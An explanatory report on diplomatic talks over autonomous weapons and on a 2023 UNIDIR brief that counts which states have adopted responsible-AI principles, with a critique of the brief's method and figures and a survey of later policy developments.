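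In den Bosch called the elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting that September. Austria's delegate was less pleased, saying that a few delegations had brought in major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. The ICRC complained that the group had only restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on the content of any bans or restrictions, 日本時事新聞 reported. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but was not in the final text. States seem to have moved little since 2022, at least on prohibitions.

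States took the same dispute to the convention's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, and argued that states could update it easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. All eight countries had sponsored at least one of the six proposals in the 2022 edition, and none had changed sides.

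The conference endorsed the September elements and told the group to turn them into a full document by 2028, again without deciding whether it would be binding. The group must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the document as a protocol. This goes further than the previous mandate, which was only to write elements, but the decision does not include the word "negotiate". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

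Support for negotiations is much wider than this outcome suggests. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority, to urge the convention's members to start negotiating. Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. The consensus rule lets these opponents block a protocol even though it would bind only the states that joined it. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel landmines, but probably without the main military powers.

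The group meets again on 1 March 2027. It must adopt its 2028 report by consensus too, so it could recommend a binding protocol only if neither Russia nor the United States objected. In September Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

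## Mapping states' principles for responsible AI, 2023

Anand's last known new project at UNIDIR was a research brief with Harry Deng, published in February 2023, on the principles governments had adopted for AI. It is the fullest statement of her approach to military AI. She and Puscas had avoided judging governments' proposals in the weapons paper, but in the brief she and Deng wanted governments to adopt rules for responsible AI and put them into practice.

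Anand and Deng use "responsible AI" to mean the use of principles, standards, codes of conduct and similar tools to keep AI lawful, ethical, safe and secure. They hoped to encourage states to adopt such tools, to increase transparency and trust, and to build a shared understanding that could later inform international rules. They did not call for a treaty or tell states which principles to choose.

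Deng's background was in trade and data rather than weapons. He had worked on digital trade policy at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and on data ethics at UN-Habitat, the UN agency for towns and cities. He had also been a cybersecurity analyst in the private sector. Anand and Deng thank Merel Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for their guidance, and Bianco for early research support. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli had written a 2019 UNIDIR study on the human element in decisions to use force. There is no record of what they advised on the brief, or of how Anand and Deng divided the work.

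### How they built the list of principles

Anand and Deng found that only two of the 193 UN members, the United States and the United Kingdom, had a set of AI principles specifically for defence. With so few defence policies to compare, they drew up a list of principles for any sector and compared states' documents, most of them civilian, against it. They argued that civilian guidance could be relevant to defence too, because AI is a general-purpose technology and armed forces work with civilian companies to build it.

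Anand and Deng started from 11 sets of principles agreed by international bodies, which they considered the most explicit evidence of shared views. Only two were specifically about defence: NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, and the guiding principles of the GGE, the forum on autonomous weapons. The rest included texts from UNESCO, the OECD and the World Health Organization. Anand and Deng call all 11 bodies "intergovernmental organisations", though one is a trade agreement and another is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose backers include Microsoft, IBM and the Pontifical Academy for Life.

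These texts gave them 18 principles, which they revised after reading states' own documents:

- They added four that featured more in national texts: international cooperation, a risk-based approach, human autonomy, and a rule against developing AI to harm or deceive people.
- They merged proportionality into compliance with law, because many states discussed it in that context.
- They split reliability into testing (which they call "resilience"), the ability to carry on if the AI fails ("redundancy") and the quality of training data.
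- They split sustainability into social benefit, economic benefit, environmental friendliness and education.

This produced 26 principles, each with a short definition. They called the list a "common taxonomy" and said it was not authoritative and they would update it as policies changed. They then checked each state's documents against it. They counted a principle whether the state had adopted it in its own right or only referred to it while explaining another.

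### What 26 states had adopted

By coincidence, there were also 26 states with principles that qualified.

| UN regional group | Members | States with qualifying principles |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 28 | 12 |
| Asia-Pacific | 55 | 11 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 2 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| African | 54 | 0 |

The count excludes France, which had written about AI in defence but had not adopted a set of principles. Australia and Canada had also chosen other tools for defence, such as frameworks for assessing ethical risks, but the count includes them because of their civilian principles. It excludes Russia because its code of ethics rules out military use.

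A state outside the 26 could still have agreed to principles through an international body. Germany, for example, is not counted, although it belongs to NATO, which had its own principles. The count of zero for Africa has the same limitation, because the GGE's guiding principles came from a forum that has African members and decides by consensus.

The brief's annex gives the number of states that had adopted each principle:

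| States | Principles |
|---|---|
| 25 | Impartiality |
| 21 | Explainability; inclusiveness |
| 20 | Safety |
| 19 | Human oversight, judgement or control; security |
| 18 | Compliance with law; responsibility; social benefit |
| 17 | Accountability; information sharing; privacy; traceability |
| 16 | Data protection |
| 12 | Human dignity; resilience |
| 11 | Risk-based approach |
| 10 | Economic benefit; human autonomy |
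| 9 | Data quality; environmental friendliness; public engagement; should not harm |
| 6 | Education |
| 5 | International cooperation |
| 2 | Redundancy |

Impartiality, inclusiveness and safety were among the five most common principles in both of the large regional groups. The clearest difference was over the risk-based approach, which means anticipating what could go wrong and acting early to prevent it. Eight of the 11 Asia-Pacific states had adopted it, compared with three of the other 15. Anand and Deng treat their regional comparison as preliminary because it covers so few states.

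Redundancy comes last but probably deserves more attention. An army has to keep operating when an enemy jams or hacks its systems, so it has more reason than most organisations to worry about depending on AI.

### From the Pentagon's text to the count

The American principles show how a state's wording was classified and counted. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense announced that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department explained "equitable" as taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. This matches the taxonomy's definition of impartiality, under which AI systems "should not create, follow or reinforce unintended biases". Without that explanation, the word could suggest equal access to the benefits of AI, which would belong under inclusiveness. Because the principle stands on its own in the American list, it would count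 as explicit, and the United States would add one to the total for impartiality.

This is a reconstruction, because Anand and Deng did not publish their coding for individual states, but the principle does not seem to fit anywhere else.

The match is not exact, because the Pentagon promised to make an effort, while the definition describes a result. In the preliminary definition, which came from the international bodies, AI was not to follow or create any "biases or discrimination", but the final version covers only unintended bias. Armed forces need that qualification because humanitarian law requires them to treat combatants differently from civilians. Someone drafting rules for AI in hiring might well prefer the stricter version, but both versions would be counted as support for impartiality.

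### Problems with the count

Anand and Deng acknowledge that their definitions reflect the "lowest common denominator" of what states meant. The resulting loss of detail is clearest for human control. The taxonomy has a single principle for "oversight, judgement or control", which 19 states had adopted. Governments had been arguing over just this sort of wording in the talks on autonomous weapons, and Anand and Puscas had set out the differences only months earlier, but the brief leaves those differences out. The 19 could include both a government that wants a person to approve every strike and one that is content for a commander to approve a two-hour mission.

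A bigger problem is that Anand and Deng use civilian documents in place of defence policy for 24 of the 26 states. They included a national document as long as it did not exclude defence, so they treated documents that didn't mention defence as if they covered it. Finland's document is about work and employment. The entry for the United Arab Emirates is a set of guidelines from Smart Dubai, which covers one emirate. Anand and Deng also say they considered only officially adopted principles, but their sources for China include an industry pledge marked "Draft for Comment".

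Some of these principles make little sense for an army. Nine states, for example, had adopted the rule against developing AI to harm people, which would forbid most weapons if taken literally. The authors warn that some principles may not apply in defence, or may apply differently.

A later comparison suggests that the choice of documents affected the ranking. In the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) compared nine national and international documents on military AI. The most common themes were reliability, safety and security, followed by traceability and explainability. Bias and effects on people came fourth of seven, whereas impartiality clearly ranked first in the 2023 count. The two rankings are only roughly comparable, because Goussac and Boulanin used broader categories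 and counted documents instead of states. Still, the 2023 ranking is probably better evidence of what governments want from AI in general than of what they want from military AI.

The figure of 25 for impartiality also appears to be an error. The regional charts show 11 states in the Western group and ten in the Asia-Pacific group, and only three states belong to other groups, so the total cannot be more than 24. Another pair of charts shows that 22 states had adopted impartiality explicitly and two implicitly. The correct total is therefore probably 24, which would still put impartiality first.

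Other numbers are also inconsistent. Safety has a total of 20, including two implicit, so 18 should be explicit. That would make it the third most common explicit principle, but it is missing from the chart of explicit principles. The chart of the most common principles omits security, which has 19 states, but includes three principles with 18.

These errors hardly change the overall ranking, but they weaken one finding. Anand and Deng write that states tended to adopt technical principles explicitly and principles about society, such as social benefit, implicitly. But by their own figures, 15 of the 18 states that adopted social benefit did so explicitly.

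### Publishing policies to build confidence

Anand and Deng hoped to increase trust, which is also the purpose of confidence-building measures. A government that knows nothing about a rival's military AI has reason to assume the worst. If the rival publishes a rule that it must test its systems and be able to switch them off, the government has a better idea of what to expect and can quote the rule if the rival breaks it. A shared list of principles makes it easier to notice what a rival has left out and to ask why.

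The drawback is that publishing principles is cheap. A state that intended to ignore them could publish exactly the same words.

Puscas, who ran a separate UNIDIR project on confidence-building measures for AI, came to a similar view. In her final report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she describes national strategies for AI in defence as an early form of such measures. These strategies can reassure others that a state means to act responsibly. But she writes that they do not by themselves build trust among adversaries, create channels of communication or clarify how states would manage an incident involving AI.

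In May 2024, UNIDIR asked diplomats from every regional group to score possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7, but only 3.3 for impact. Agreeing on principles for particular high-risk uses of AI scored highest for impact, at 3.6, and 3.2 for acceptability. Puscas calls the results illustrative, since only some states took part. The results suggest that states find it easiest to agree to publish documents because doing so commits them to little.

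There is no evidence that Anand contributed to this project. Puscas is the sole author of all three of its main reports. In the 2022 framing paper, she thanks only Persi Paoli. In *AI and International Security* (2023), a survey of the risks, she thanks two other UNIDIR colleagues and outside experts and reviewers, but not Anand. In the 2024 report, she thanks unnamed UNIDIR experts who attended an internal workshop, but Anand had probably left by then. Anand and Puscas were writing about autonomous weapons together when the project began, so they may well have discussed it, but that would not make Anand a contributor.

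### The AI Policy Portal

Anand and Deng planned to refine their taxonomy with data from UNIDIR's AI Policy Portal, an online database of national policies. UNIDIR soft-launched the portal in December 2022, two months before the brief came out, and presented it in full on 15 May 2023. Delegates to the GGE were among those invited.

The portal has a profile of each of the 193 UN members, with links to official documents. Users can compare states and look for gaps in their policies, but the portal cannot show whether a government follows its own policy. It draws on public sources and on material that governments send in, according to UNIDIR's 2024 factsheet. The government submissions could correct one weakness of the brief, whose authors relied on desk research and warned that they might have missed documents because of translation problems.

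UNIDIR modelled the portal on its older Cyber Policy Portal, which it describes as a "confidence building tool". Because the newer portal uses public sources, it avoids some of the problems of relying on governments to report on themselves. Puscas recounts that members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report on their own activities, but few do so consistently, and a report that contradicts public information can reduce trust. In 2024, the supporters of the team that maintains the newer portal included Russia as well as the United Kingdom, France and Germany, which may have made it more acceptable to rival governments.

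By July 2026, UNIDIR's website listed an "AI, Peace and Security Portal" instead, probably the same tool under a new name. It is unclear whether Anand helped build the original. No updated version of the taxonomy appears to be public.

### The second phase and later principles

Anand and Deng saw putting principles into practice as essential, and they left that subject to a second phase of the project. This phase was to involve interviews and workshops on how armed forces apply their principles, what training people need and how to ensure civilian suppliers follow the same rules. UNIDIR does not appear to have published anything labelled as this second phase. Anand left within about three months of the brief, which may be part of the reason.

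UNIDIR's AI team continued to work on the subject. The closest successor to the 2023 brief is probably *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024), which helps states write a strategy for security and defence rather than comparing what they have already written. Yasmin Afina reported on a series of regional consultations on responsible military AI in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). Persi Paoli advised on that work, as he had on the 2023 brief. These publications overlap with the planned second phase, but UNIDIR may not have considered them its continuation.

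Goussac and Boulanin have since addressed the question about suppliers, recommending that governments turn each principle into specific requirements, such as acceptable error rates and testing procedures, before they sign a contract. This would be difficult for the Pentagon's "equitable" principle because the policy documents do not specify which kinds of bias they cover, and bias is hard to find in a system trained on a very large dataset.

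It is also hard to tell how far the two countries with defence principles in 2023 have applied them. In 2024 the United Kingdom made responsible practices mandatory for all defence projects that include AI, and each part of the defence ministry then named a senior officer for responsible AI. But the UK's new procurement model that year does not explicitly cover these commitments. In the United States, the Secretary of War told his department in January 2026 to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Goussac and Boulanin say it is unclear how the department will follow its principles while buying AI much faster.

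Few states have joined these two. In February 2026, Goussac and Boulanin named four states with national principles for military AI: France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They counted a 2019 French report that Anand and Deng had considered and excluded, so by the stricter 2023 standard the number has risen only from two to three. The addition is Japan, whose defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on defence systems that use AI. The true number may be higher, because other governments may have principles that are unpublished or hard to find. Australia, for example, now has a defence AI policy that draws on its allies' policies.

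Anand and Deng expected more states to adopt defence principles within a few years, but predicted that some would use other tools. The second prediction has held up better, as many more governments have endorsed international texts, including a US-led declaration in 2023, a "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit led by the Netherlands and South Korea, and a declaration on human control from the Paris AI summit in 2025. These texts are not binding, and a government can endorse one without writing a policy for its own armed forces, which may be why national principles have spread slowly.
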